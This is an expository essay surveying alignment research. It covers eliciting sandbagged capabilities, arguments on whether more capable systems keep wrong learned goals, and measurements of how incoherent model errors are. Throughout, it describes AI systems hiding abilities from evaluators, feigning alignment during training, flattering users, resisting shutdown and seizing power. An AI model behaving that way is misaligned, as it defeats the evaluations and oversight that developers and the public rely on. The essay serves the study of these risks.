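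In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), GPT-3.5 correctly completed 45.42% of ordinary code snippets and 22.89% of bug-prone ones. But bug-prone code may be harder to write, so part of this difference probably reflects a lack of skill. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving Codex the same tasks with different prompts.

### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Shah and colleagues similarly require that a little tuning would get a model to do the intended task in the new situation. The tuning can be a better prompt or fine-tuning on a small amount of data, as long as it is little compared with learning the task from scratch. They call this definition of capability provisional. They define a model's goals as the capabilities it shows without any tuning.

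The comparison with learning from scratch seems to overstate what a model could already do. Someone who speaks Spanish can learn Italian much faster than a baby learns its first language, but that doesn't mean they could speak Italian all along. Likewise, a model may have only a head start on a skill and learn the rest from a little tuning.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) looks instead at what the prompt contains. In the paper's terms, a model *exhibits* a capability if it does the task well, and *possesses* the capability if it would do so with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. If the task is to translate French words into English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't. Similarly, one can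 ask whether fine-tuning examples contain what the model needs to succeed.

Training on a single example can sometimes teach a model how to succeed at a task. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained several models on one winning game of tic-tac-toe, and most of them then won almost every game. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. The wins therefore showed little about whether the models could already play. By contrast, one worked answer to a science question doesn't contain the answers to other science questions. If a model's score on those other questions jumps after it has seen one answer, it probably knew much of the material already.

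The number of examples is therefore a poor guide on its own. Greenblatt and colleagues found another reason for this. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, so they knew the models had the skills, then tried to recover those skills without it. When the task required a long answer, such as a program, one correct demonstration was often enough to restore most of the performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model so little to learn from. The models had the skills in both cases, but a fixed limit on the number of examples could have made them seem to lack the skills for multiple choice.

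*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that the usual measures of fine-tuning, such as accuracy and the amount of data required, don't cleanly separate training that reveals a skill the model already has from training that teaches it. The paper proposes an information-theoretic measure and uses toy models to work out when it indicates one or the other. For now, researchers mostly have to judge case by case whether the training examples could have taught the model what it did afterward.

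### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have a similar problem with people and animals. Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, they have distinguished *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. Competence in this sense is close to what AI researchers call capability. It differs from the red-seeking maze agent's competence, which is how well the agent reaches what it pursues.

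The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs, because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Language models can fail for equally superficial reasons. A model that has only learned to continue text may be unable to answer in the required format, yet assign a higher probability to the right ending of the test story than to the wrong one. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, since people often get instructions and practice trials while models have to answer on the first attempt.

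Van Duijn and colleagues warn of two opposite errors. One is anthropomorphism, or reading human-like tendencies into a model's output too readily. The other is dismissing a capacity because the model doesn't exercise it in a recognizably human way, or holding the model to a standard that people wouldn't meet either. Someone who makes the second error may take a failed test as proof that a model lacks a skill.

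Anthropomorphism can make a model look misaligned when it is merely incompetent. A person who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme can normally recognize or write one. Some models define it correctly and then fail to apply it, in ways that nobody who understood the definition would. Chen and colleagues allow researchers to infer that a model has a skill from its success at another task that requires it, but this is only safe if the model needs the skill for that task. A model can evidently define a rhyme scheme without being able to use one, so a correct definition followed by a bad poem doesn't show that the model was holding back.

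Even success at the same kind of task may not show that a model could have done what was asked. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely English, but only 13% when the sentence was unlikely. One could say that GPT-4 can decode the cipher but too often writes something more plausible instead, or that its skill consists partly in guessing likely sentences and so doesn't extend to unlikely ones. More successes with likely sentences wouldn't help decide between these descriptions. It would help to see whether a small amount of tuning on unlikely sentences improved its decoding of other unlikely ones.

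### Abilities that a model does not show

Developers test models for dangerous abilities, but a low score is reassuring only if the model can't do the task. The model might instead be *sandbagging*, or concealing what it can do. Researchers study this by training models to underperform under certain conditions. Because they know what these models can do, they can check how much of that ability a method recovers.

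Prompting is an unreliable way to recover hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed, and asked a second team to identify the underperforming ones. The second team tried many prompts, but some improved the ordinary models just as much. It never found a principled way to tell whether an improvement meant that a model had been underperforming.

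Fine-tuning worked much better for recovering ability. One correct demonstration of a task restored the underperforming models' full performance on it. But fine-tuning sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement could show that a model had unused ability without showing why it was unused. Even when allowed to train the models, the second team classified only two of the five correctly, partly because it ran out of time to try this training on one kind of task.

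Fine-tuning on correct examples is still the most widely used method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes an alternative that changes a model's internal activity but not its weights. In eleven models trained to hide their abilities, it recovered as much performance on multiple-choice questions as fine-tuning did. The evidence for programming is limited to three models that specialize in code. Leaving the weights unchanged makes it somewhat harder to argue that the researchers taught the model the skill, although an outside intervention can also supply information.

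These successes may not carry over to a model that hides its abilities for reasons of its own. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities might be harder to elicit from such a model than from one researchers have trained to underperform, and that it might adapt to resist elicitation. Both underperforming models in their main experiment also came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers.

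A failed elicitation is weaker evidence than a successful one, as Greenblatt and colleagues' results illustrate. In one of their tasks, a model had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code. Fine-tuning on good explanations never brought it close to its performance with the password, probably because it couldn't imitate those explanations well. Anyone who didn't know about the password would have underestimated the model. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the tuned models outperformed it but still fell short of their own ability. This could become a serious problem for tasks that models do better than people, since nobody could write good enough demonstrations.

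Researchers can therefore never quite prove that a model is unable to do something, since there may always be a prompt or training method they haven't tried. They can be more confident that the model is unable if many methods have failed, preferably ones that have recovered hidden skills in other models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says there is no clear point at which to stop, because there will always be another way to improve a model's performance. Its working standard is to try as hard as a motivated bad actor would. It cites a case where access to tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised scores on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times.

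That standard is better suited to estimating how much harm a model could help cause than to deciding whether the model was holding back. If a model can do a task only with a tool that the researchers added, its earlier failure without the tool isn't evidence that it was holding back.

### The test applied to Codex

One part of the definition is that the model fails to do what its users would have wanted, and Codex clearly meets it. People who ask for a program generally want one that works, and some of the prompts included an explicit request for one. After buggy examples, Codex more often wrote programs that failed the tests.

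Condition (a) requires that Codex was capable of writing better code. It solved more of the same problems after correct examples. Those examples were solutions to other problems, so they were more like the request to imitate a translator than like the dictionary. However, Shah and colleagues' criterion requires the model to be capable in the situation where it failed, which here means after buggy examples, and the bugs may have confused Codex. Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose common bugs, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos. One could check more directly by lightly fine-tuning a copy of Codex to write correct solutions after buggy examples, then testing it on new problems. If it learned this quickly, confusion would be a poor explanation.

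The evidence for condition (b) is weaker. Chen and colleagues assumed that a little fine-tuning would enable Codex to detect an instruction to write correct code, and concluded that it could distinguish users who want buggy code from users who don't. The instruction improved Codex's code slightly, so it had some influence. But the improvement may have been small because Codex barely understood the instruction. Codex had learned to continue code, and presumably few programmers on GitHub write comments asking for correct code in spite of earlier bugs. If Codex didn't understand the request, it was incompetent by Chen and colleagues' own standard.

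If we accept both conditions, Codex was misaligned with its users on these prompts. It might have behaved differently with one bug in a long program, and later models trained to follow instructions may also behave differently. Elicitation can show that a model had an ability it didn't use, but its failure to use that ability is evidence of its propensity only in the conditions tested. For instance, the models that Everitt and colleagues tested measured blocks carefully when that was their whole task, but less carefully when it was part of a larger one.

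Some readers objected to the word "misaligned" because Codex was doing what OpenAI had trained it to do. It was trained to predict the most likely continuation, and buggy code is often followed by more buggy code. The reply is that users still don't get what they want, and that an agent which exploits a badly written reward function is also doing what it was trained to do. Both sides can be right, because the objection compares Codex's behavior with its training objective, while the reply compares it with what users want. The mismatch that Chen and colleagues found is mainly between that objective and what users want, which makes it a failure of outer alignment.

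A test for inner alignment would have to replace the user's wishes in the definition with the training objective. A model would then fail if it did something that training would have scored badly, although it was capable of something that would have scored well. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets no reward under its training objective, so it would fail if a little tuning were enough to make it fetch the coin. Codex would probably pass, since many of its bugs were good predictions, which training would have scored well.

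## The arguments on whether greater ability removes a wrong learned goal

Suppose a little tuning is enough to make the CoinRun agent fetch the coin. A better learner might not have needed the tuning. Someone who had played other video games would probably guess from the training levels alone that the goal was to get the coin, even though running to the right earned just as much. People who see inner alignment as a capability expect AI systems to make such guesses more reliably as they become more able. Their opponents expect a more able system to run faster but still pass the coin just as often. Most of the arguments on both sides are about general ability, not model size or training compute as such.

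### Learning the right lesson

One argument for the capability view treats a wrong learned objective as an ordinary mistake in learning:

1. A system with the wrong learned objective did well in training but drew the wrong conclusion about new situations, which is a generalization error.
2. Better learners make fewer generalization errors.
3. Better learners will therefore have the wrong objective less often.

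There is some evidence for this. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, but it also followed them in French. "Follow instructions" and "follow instructions in English" fit the English training equally well, but the model learned something closer to the first. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) suggests that it had learned a representation of obedience that applied across languages.

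A second argument starts from understanding:

1. To pursue what people want in an unfamiliar situation, a system has to work out what they would want there.
2. Working this out is an ability, and it improves with the rest of the system's understanding.
3. Once a system understands what people want, it takes little further training to make it pursue that.
4. Greater ability therefore makes the right objective easier to instil.

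*Value generalisation theory of change* supports the first two steps. We know what "prevent human suffering" means in typical situations, but nobody can define suffering rigorously for every possible future. When a system starts to describe the world in new terms, its old goals may no longer be well defined, and it has to extend them. According to the essay, this skill will be crucial for alignment. A system without this skill could start with the right goal but lose that goal as its picture of the world changed.

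### Judging and doing

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, makes a bolder claim. He had read a paper on training language models with human feedback, which conjectured that the reward model, the part that scores outputs, usually generalizes better than the policy that produces them. His argument is roughly this:

1. Alignment depends on judging whether outcomes are good, while capability depends on bringing them about.
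2. Judging outcomes is easier to learn than bringing them about.
3. What is easier to learn carries over to new situations more reliably.
4. Alignment should therefore carry over further than capabilities do.

Most of Millidge's evidence is for the second step. Reward models are often a small component on top of a large model, and they work well although developers put little effort into training them. Language models can classify situations as ethical or unethical about as well as people can. In mathematics, checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. People rarely mistake a bad situation for a good one, but they often fail to get what they want. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. Millidge adds that a system can handle uncertainty about values by treating anything unfamiliar as bad, whereas a system with an uncertain model of the world has to explore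 in the right way to get anything done.

This makes it plausible that an able system can judge outcomes by human standards, but it's less clear that the system will act on those judgments. Someone who checks a proof already has the rules of logic, whereas inner alignment concerns which rules a system has learned to apply to its own actions. The red-seeking agent can easily judge whether it has reached something red. Children know what they want, but that is often not what their parents reward. A child who tidies her room for sweets may not want a tidy room. Caution about unfamiliar things also helps little if the system is confidently wrong.

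Millidge concedes part of this. He says it's trivial to make an explicit planner plan for a given set of values, but that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that acts partly on learned habits. He also warns that a policy trained directly against a reward model may find outputs that the reward model wrongly scores as good, especially if the policy is much more powerful than the reward model.

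### Objectives with equal scores

The main argument on the other side is that training often can't tell the right objective from a wrong one:

1. Training selects systems by how well they score.
2. If two objectives call for the same behaviour in every training situation, equally skilled systems with those objectives get the same score.
3. More skill improves both systems' scores equally.
4. Neither the score nor greater skill therefore favours the intended objective over the other.

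The wrong objective may not be a generalization error, because the rule "go right" fits everything the CoinRun agent saw in training. Only someone who knows what the developers wanted can call the rule a mistake, and the agent could not have learned what they wanted from its rewards.

Ngo and colleagues apply the argument to modern AI systems. A highly capable model may understand what its developers wanted without adopting that goal, because the model doesn't choose its goals. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network to reduce its loss, selects for low loss and for whatever the network and training method are biased towards, such as simple goals. Ngo and colleagues expect systems to learn goals that consistently correlate with reward, and they name several unintended ones that might. One is being convincing rather than truthful, which earns more reward when the people who give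 feedback hold false beliefs. This is mainly a failure of outer alignment, since the feedback does reward being convincing. A system might also aim at the recorded reward itself, or at acquiring resources, which help with many tasks. More varied training would break many accidental correlations, but resources would still be useful in most of the new tasks.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post written at Goodfire AI, adds an argument about how models correct their mistakes. Suppose a model has learned a false rule that answers to problems with logarithms usually start with the digit 2. It uses one of these answers to design a bridge, and the simulated bridge behaves wrongly. The model can trace the error to the logarithm and stop trusting the rule, because the error interferes with what it is trying to do.

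Now suppose the model was meant to learn to be nice, but its training also rewarded some flattery, and it has come to value seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice this desire, but nothing in the world will show it that the desire is wrong. If it changes its desires, it will judge the change by the desires it already has. It might drop the flattery, drop the niceness, or merge the two into something new. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* concludes that slightly broken capabilities tend to repair themselves, unlike slightly broken alignment.

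The post also points out that almost any training improves general ability, even when developers make mistakes. A model accidentally trained on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data would still learn a lot, but a similar mistake with data about values would give it the wrong values. An AI with human-like empathy might even score worse than a less empathetic one, because it would spend time wondering whether it should be doing ten million calculus problems. Training would then favour the wrong objective, which is worse than favouring neither.

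The contrast between beliefs and goals is slightly overstated, because goals also get correction from outside. Developers who notice flattery can penalize it, and users complain when a model misunderstands them. But that correction comes only from people, and only when they notice something is wrong. And users' complaints may correct only the model's beliefs about what users want.

This correction might even be useless for some systems. A deceptively aligned system earns the same reward as an aligned one, because it behaves well in training to protect its own goal. Ngo and colleagues add that its high reward would make people more likely to trust and deploy it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), by a researcher at Anthropic, points out that training on outcomes then puts no pressure on the system's goals, so they can stay wrong or drift further.

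Only a fairly able system could do this, because it would have to plan far ahead and detect when it is being trained. Ngo and colleagues tested a small part of this ability by asking GPT-4 whether news articles could have been in its pretraining data, the text from which it first learned to predict language, and it answered correctly every time. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that this is a long way from distinguishing training from real use, but a system that couldn't pass this test would have trouble making that distinction.

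The kind of training being scaled up also matters. In early 2024, the Anthropic researcher put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from scaling up pretraining alone at 5–10%. By late 2025, the researcher had lowered this estimate to 1–5%, because much larger pretrained models still behaved like predictors rather than agents with goals. The researcher was more worried about extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as running a company, that reward gathering resources and influence. At the time, the researcher thought developers had done little of this training.

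### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares thinks that a large gain in ability would make alignment worse. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that some AI system will at some point generalize well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in each. He calls this the *sharp left turn*, and expects the system's good behaviour to fall apart when it happens. One can set out his reasoning as follows:

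1. Many different kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so capable systems come to think in similar ways.
2. This way of thinking serves almost any goal, and nothing comparable draws systems towards the goals people want.
3. Habits such as accepting shutdown get in the way of most goals, so a better planner has more reason to work around them.
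4. When a system's ability suddenly grows, its skills will therefore carry over to new situations and its alignment won't.

He imagines a team that trains its AI in simulated worlds to let certain characters switch it off and to avoid stripping the landscape for resources. The training works, and the team concludes that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI still avoids wishful thinking, as it learned to in training, because that helps with whatever it wants, but it no longer lets itself be switched off, because that would get in the way.

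The first two steps restate the argument from equal scores. The third adds that greater ability can lead an agent to act against its training, but only if the agent already has goals that shutdown would frustrate and accepts shutdown out of habit rather than because it cares about doing so. Soares assumes both conditions. Whether they hold depends on what the training instilled, so the sharp left turn seems to reveal or worsen an existing flaw rather than create one.

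Soares's main evidence is human evolution. People came to understand genetic fitness, but they didn't start to eat and have sex for its sake. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, replies that evolution couldn't have aimed people directly at genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept until recently. AI systems learn what "helpful" and "honest" mean before later training shapes what they pursue. Carlsmith thinks this makes their motivations more likely to be built from such concepts. Soares had already granted that, unlike natural selection, people can foresee problems and adjust training.

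The two also disagree about how much to learn from present systems. Soares says that a model's good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way, since he would expect them before the sharp left turn. Carlsmith objects that people who worry about alignment often count an AI's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence for their view, but don't count good behaviour against it. Soares is consistent as long as he treats good and bad behaviour the same way. If his theory and his critics' theory both predict good behaviour now, that behaviour is not evidence for or against a sharp left turn. Soares admits that his position is inconvenient because sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it's too late.

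### What orthogonality implies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) proposes the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that, with some caveats, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Stuart Armstrong's *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* gives the wording as "could in principle be combined" and compares the thesis to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. By "intelligence" Armstrong means something like skill at solving problems.

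If the thesis is true, no level of intelligence guarantees that a system will want what people want. A brilliant system could care only about red objects, so nobody can infer from a system's ability alone that its goals are good.

The thesis doesn't imply that such a system is likely. Adults of almost any height could in principle have almost any weight, but tall people still tend to weigh more. Similarly, a training method might give nearly every capable system the intended goal, and the thesis would still be true. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a philosophical commentary, stresses the words "could be" in Bostrom's reply to critics, which supposes that an AI could be programmed with stable, overwhelming final goals. This is compatible with many real systems having weak or changeable goals, or none.

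Millidge's claim is about what training tends to produce, so he can accept orthogonality. The argument from equal scores is also about training, and it depends on a much weaker premise than orthogonality, that at least one unintended objective fits the training as well as the intended one does.

### Knowing a goal and having it

"Learning what people want" can mean learning a fact about people or acquiring an aim. A con artist has to know what his victims want just as well as a friend would, but he uses the knowledge to cheat them.

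The two sides largely agree that AI systems will understand human values better as they grow more capable. Millidge thinks it increasingly unlikely that they will fail to understand those values, and Soares also expects them to do better on tests of this understanding. But Soares notes that although chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, this is no reason to think a more intelligent chimpanzee would be more willing than a more intelligent squirrel to give up hunger and eat purely for the sake of its genes. According to *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, the main obstacle isn't that AIs end up confused about what their supervisors want them to want. A model could in principle want to value whatever its trainers want it to value, and it would then use its knowledge to correct its other goals. But somebody would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough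 for it to dominate the rest.

The disputed step in the argument from understanding is therefore the third, that an able system needs only a little training to pursue what it already understands. Carlsmith offers some evidence for this step, noting that developers have got fairly aligned behaviour from language models with quite basic methods, and that this behaviour carries over fairly well to inputs somewhat different from the training data. Ngo and colleagues would presumably reply that a model with a different goal could use the same understanding to work out what its supervisors want to see.

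Carlsmith also observes, in another essay of the series, that developers have a very hard time making models' good behaviour withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training. This counts against the step, because the models are capable of the good behaviour, people can tell when it fails, and the tests are safe to run. If ability and understanding were enough, one would expect developers to have fixed this problem first. However, some jailbreaks presumably work by misleading the model about what it is being asked, and those are at least partly failures of skill.

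### What decides between candidate goals

Bayes' rule gives a rough way to combine the two sides' arguments. Let A be the intended goal and B an unintended one. Then

P(A | training) / P(B | training) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(training | A) / P(training | B)]

The left side is the odds that the system ends up with A rather than B. The first ratio on the right is the learner's bias between the two goals before training. The second is how much better A fits what training rewarded. Real training follows this rule only loosely, but the formula separates the two influences.

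In the mazes where every door is red, reaching doors and reaching red things fit equally well, so the second ratio is 1 and more of these mazes will not change the odds. Suppose the learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of red things, perhaps because colour is easier to detect than shape, and each maze with a blue door triples the odds in favour of doors (both numbers are invented). After two blue-door mazes the odds are even, and after four they are 9 to 1 in favour of doors.

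The argument from equal scores is correct when the second ratio is 1, but it doesn't show that the learner will acquire the wrong goal. Which goal it acquires depends on its built-in preference, and greater ability can shift that preference towards either one. A larger network may represent "door" as easily as "red". InstructGPT had a helpful bias, since "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". But simplicity doesn't always favour what people want. "Acquire resources" is simpler than "acquire resources, but only in ways people would approve of".

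Different learners can also respond differently to the same data. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes the common practice of training a cheaper "student" model on another model's outputs. Even after developers have removed the visibly bad outputs, one student may pick up the original model's unwanted traits while another does not. A developer who checks only the data could miss this.

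Greater ability can also change the second ratio by bringing an agent into situations where the two goals lead to different actions. The tree-chopping agent was still learning when it became good enough to cut down every tree, so the lost reward eventually trained it to cut down fewer. If it had become that good only after training ended, nothing would have corrected it. If an agent behaves well in training in order to protect another goal, the second ratio goes back to 1 even in mazes with blue doors, because the agent walks to the blue doors as long as it thinks it is being trained.

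*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes how greater ability can also change which character a language model takes on, such as an AI from fiction or a real superintelligence as the model imagines it. Each character may be aligned or misaligned. Reinforcement learning favours the fictional characters while the model is too weak to play a superintelligence well, but a stronger model scores higher by playing one. This selects for both aligned and misaligned superintelligences, and the argument gives no reason to expect one over the other. But a misaligned superintelligence would hide its aims much better than a villain from fiction, so developers would find it harder to train away.

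### How likely and how harmful

A commenter on *2-D Robustness* suggested that capability failures may go away with scale while alignment failures become worse. "Worse" could mean that wrong goals become more common or that each one does more harm, and frequency and harm can move in opposite directions.

Ngo and colleagues illustrate the second with a planning agent that has one learned model to predict the results of its actions and another to score those predicted results. Better predictions make the agent less likely to blunder. But if the scoring model is biased, better predictions also make the agent more effective at reaching results that score well but aren't good, even if the bias hasn't grown.

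Even a small flaw in an agent's goals can matter if the agent is very able. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to value both honesty and making as much money as possible, but whose idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. If it can think of only three ways to make money, it may never find one that it considers honest and we don't. If it can think of thousands, it probably will, and such a scheme may well be among the most profitable.

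Suppose a weak system has a 20% chance of having the wrong goal and would then do 1 unit of harm, for an expected harm of 0.2. A strong system has only a 2% chance but would do 100 units of harm, for an expected harm of 2. The capability view would be right that ability made the wrong goal rarer, but its critics could correctly reply that expected harm had increased tenfold. Someone who mainly wants a reliable product may care most about the chance of a wrong goal, while someone who worries about catastrophe may care most about the expected harm.

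### Whether the goal has to be exactly right

Carlsmith questions how much harm an imperfect goal would do. His essay on AI motivations responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that AI systems will end up with strange drives that lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems. Carlsmith finds strange drives quite plausible. He also accepts that a system pursuing even slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme power would produce a result roughly worthless to people.

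But Carlsmith doesn't think developers should build such a system. He thinks they should aim for one that follows instructions and rejects options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. That system needs motives that apply to its actions and not only to their results. For example, an agent that refuses to lie checks whether what it is about to say is a lie. It doesn't try to minimize the number of lies in the world, and it won't tell one lie now to avoid telling five later. Motives like this can be somewhat odd and still be safe, as long as they lead the system to refuse in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make on doctored pictures but can still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike their training data.

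A system with some desire for power also needn't act on it. According to Carlsmith, Soares and Yudkowsky assume that a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI, so even a slight desire for power would be enough to motivate one. If the system has few ways to seize power, dislikes most of them and might fail, a slight desire may not be enough. This reply is most convincing for systems of intermediate ability, which Carlsmith's plan relies on to help with research on aligning stronger ones.

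Carlsmith replies that the learned objective doesn't have to match the intended one everywhere, only closely enough in the cases that matter. Greater ability makes even this harder in some ways. People will want some AI systems to pursue long-term results, such as making money over several years, and a very able system may find a way to gain power that its scruples don't quite rule out. He calls this concern real, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives in systems more intelligent than people.

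Developers also can't test the most important cases directly. To see whether a system would refuse a real chance to take over, they would have to give it one, and if it took it, they couldn't try again. Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although the friend has never had a good opportunity, and engineers landed people on the Moon without a rehearsal on the surface. But as a system becomes more able, more situations give it dangerous options, and fewer allow a safe test. A system good enough at hacking might be unsafe to test on most existing computer networks.

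## Whether errors are consistent or random as models grow

A wrong goal does the most harm when a system pursues it consistently. The CoinRun agent ran to the end of one level after another, but an agent that did so on one attempt and wandered about on the next would be less effective and easier to notice. In his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein noted that people who fear a misaligned superintelligence usually assume it will single-mindedly pursue one goal. Yet humans, apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, pursue inconsistent goals and often sabotage themselves. He suggested that agents generally become less coherent as they become more intelligent.

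He tested this idea with a small survey. Four volunteers made a list of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, and well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked them by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well one could explain an entry's behaviour as the pursuit of a single consistent set of goals. Among living creatures, institutions and models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

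The rankings of intelligence agreed fairly well, but those of coherence differed widely. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and offered another explanation for its result: crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand fewer of the things crows do. Readers of the essay suggested that clever animals' behaviour looks less uniform because they act in more kinds of surroundings. They also suggested that if an institution can become famous by being either intelligent or coherent, the two traits may be negatively related among famous institutions even if they are unrelated in general.

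A less coherent agent can still be more effective if it has more total capability. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. A hypothetical agent with 10 units of capability that applies 80% of them coherently would have an effective capability of 8, while one with 100 units that applies 30% of them coherently would have 30.

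### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team, which did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They ask a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the separate answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

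error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average and all its error comes from variation between them.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, so the target is always 1. One model always fails the same 20% of questions. Its average score on each of those questions is 0, so its bias² there is (1 − 0)² = 1 and its variance is 0. It makes no errors on the other questions, so its average bias² over the whole test is 0.2. A second model fails each question in 20% of attempts. Its average score on each question is 0.8, so its bias² is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

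| The model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same 20% of questions | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Fails every question in 20% of attempts | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

The two models would get the same exam grade, but only the second might do better if someone asked it again.

More generally, a model that fails every question with probability p has an error of p and a bias² of p², so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. If the second model's failure rate fell to 5%, its error-incoherence would rise from 0.8 to 0.95, even though its answers would be more uniform. Error-incoherence describes only the errors that remain, so a model with a high value isn't necessarily erratic overall.

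For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared error, and found similar patterns with both. They also assumed that every answer key is correct. If a key is wrong, a model that reliably gives the true answer will seem to have a large bias.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier reasoning models in the summer of 2025, and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used four kinds of task:

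- GPQA, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science
- MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in general knowledge
- SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs faults in real software and automatic tests check the result
- safety questions from a collection called Model-Written Evals, which ask, for example, whether the model would accept changes to its training objective (the team used the questions that people had written).

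Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question. On the two exams, the researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt, using ten sets of examples with three attempts per set, so some of the variance they measured there comes from sensitivity to the prompt rather than chance.

On SWE-bench, consistency was measured by comparing which tests the repaired software passed in each attempt. Two attempts that fail the same test for different reasons count as consistent, so this measure may miss some of the inconsistency in an agent's behaviour.

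In every kind of task, errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. When the researchers removed the options from the safety questions, they no longer had a fixed target for measuring bias, so they measured how much the meaning of the answers varied. This variation also generally rose with the length of the reasoning.

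Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. Making more mistakes doesn't necessarily mean making a larger share of inconsistent ones, which weakens one LessWrong reader's argument that the finding is trivial because models obviously make more mistakes on harder tasks. For example, if a model fails every question with the same probability p, its error-incoherence is 1 − p, which falls as failures become more common.

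To hold difficulty fixed, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had much higher error-incoherence. Splitting the SWE-bench attempts by number of actions gave a similar result.

Another critic pointed out that this still doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. A question may have only one or two answers that can be plausibly defended with a short argument, but several that can be defended with a long one. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. A model may also reason for longer on some attempts because it has already run into trouble.

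One of the paper's experiments fits this second explanation. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself caused incoherence, incoherence should have risen. The researchers think larger budgets probably give models more opportunity to backtrack and correct themselves.

Averaging several answers also makes errors more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the example above, averaging four of the second model's scores would cut its variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and its error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. This works for exam answers, but averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as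 deleting a database.

### The effect of size

To study the effect of model size, the researchers grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. As models grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy.

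The difference comes from variance, which fell quickly on easy questions and slowly on hard ones as models grew, while bias fell at about the same rate in all groups. In an invented example, a small model might have a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 on hard questions, and a large model might have 0.05 of each. The large model has a quarter of the total error and half the variance, but its error-incoherence is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the small model.

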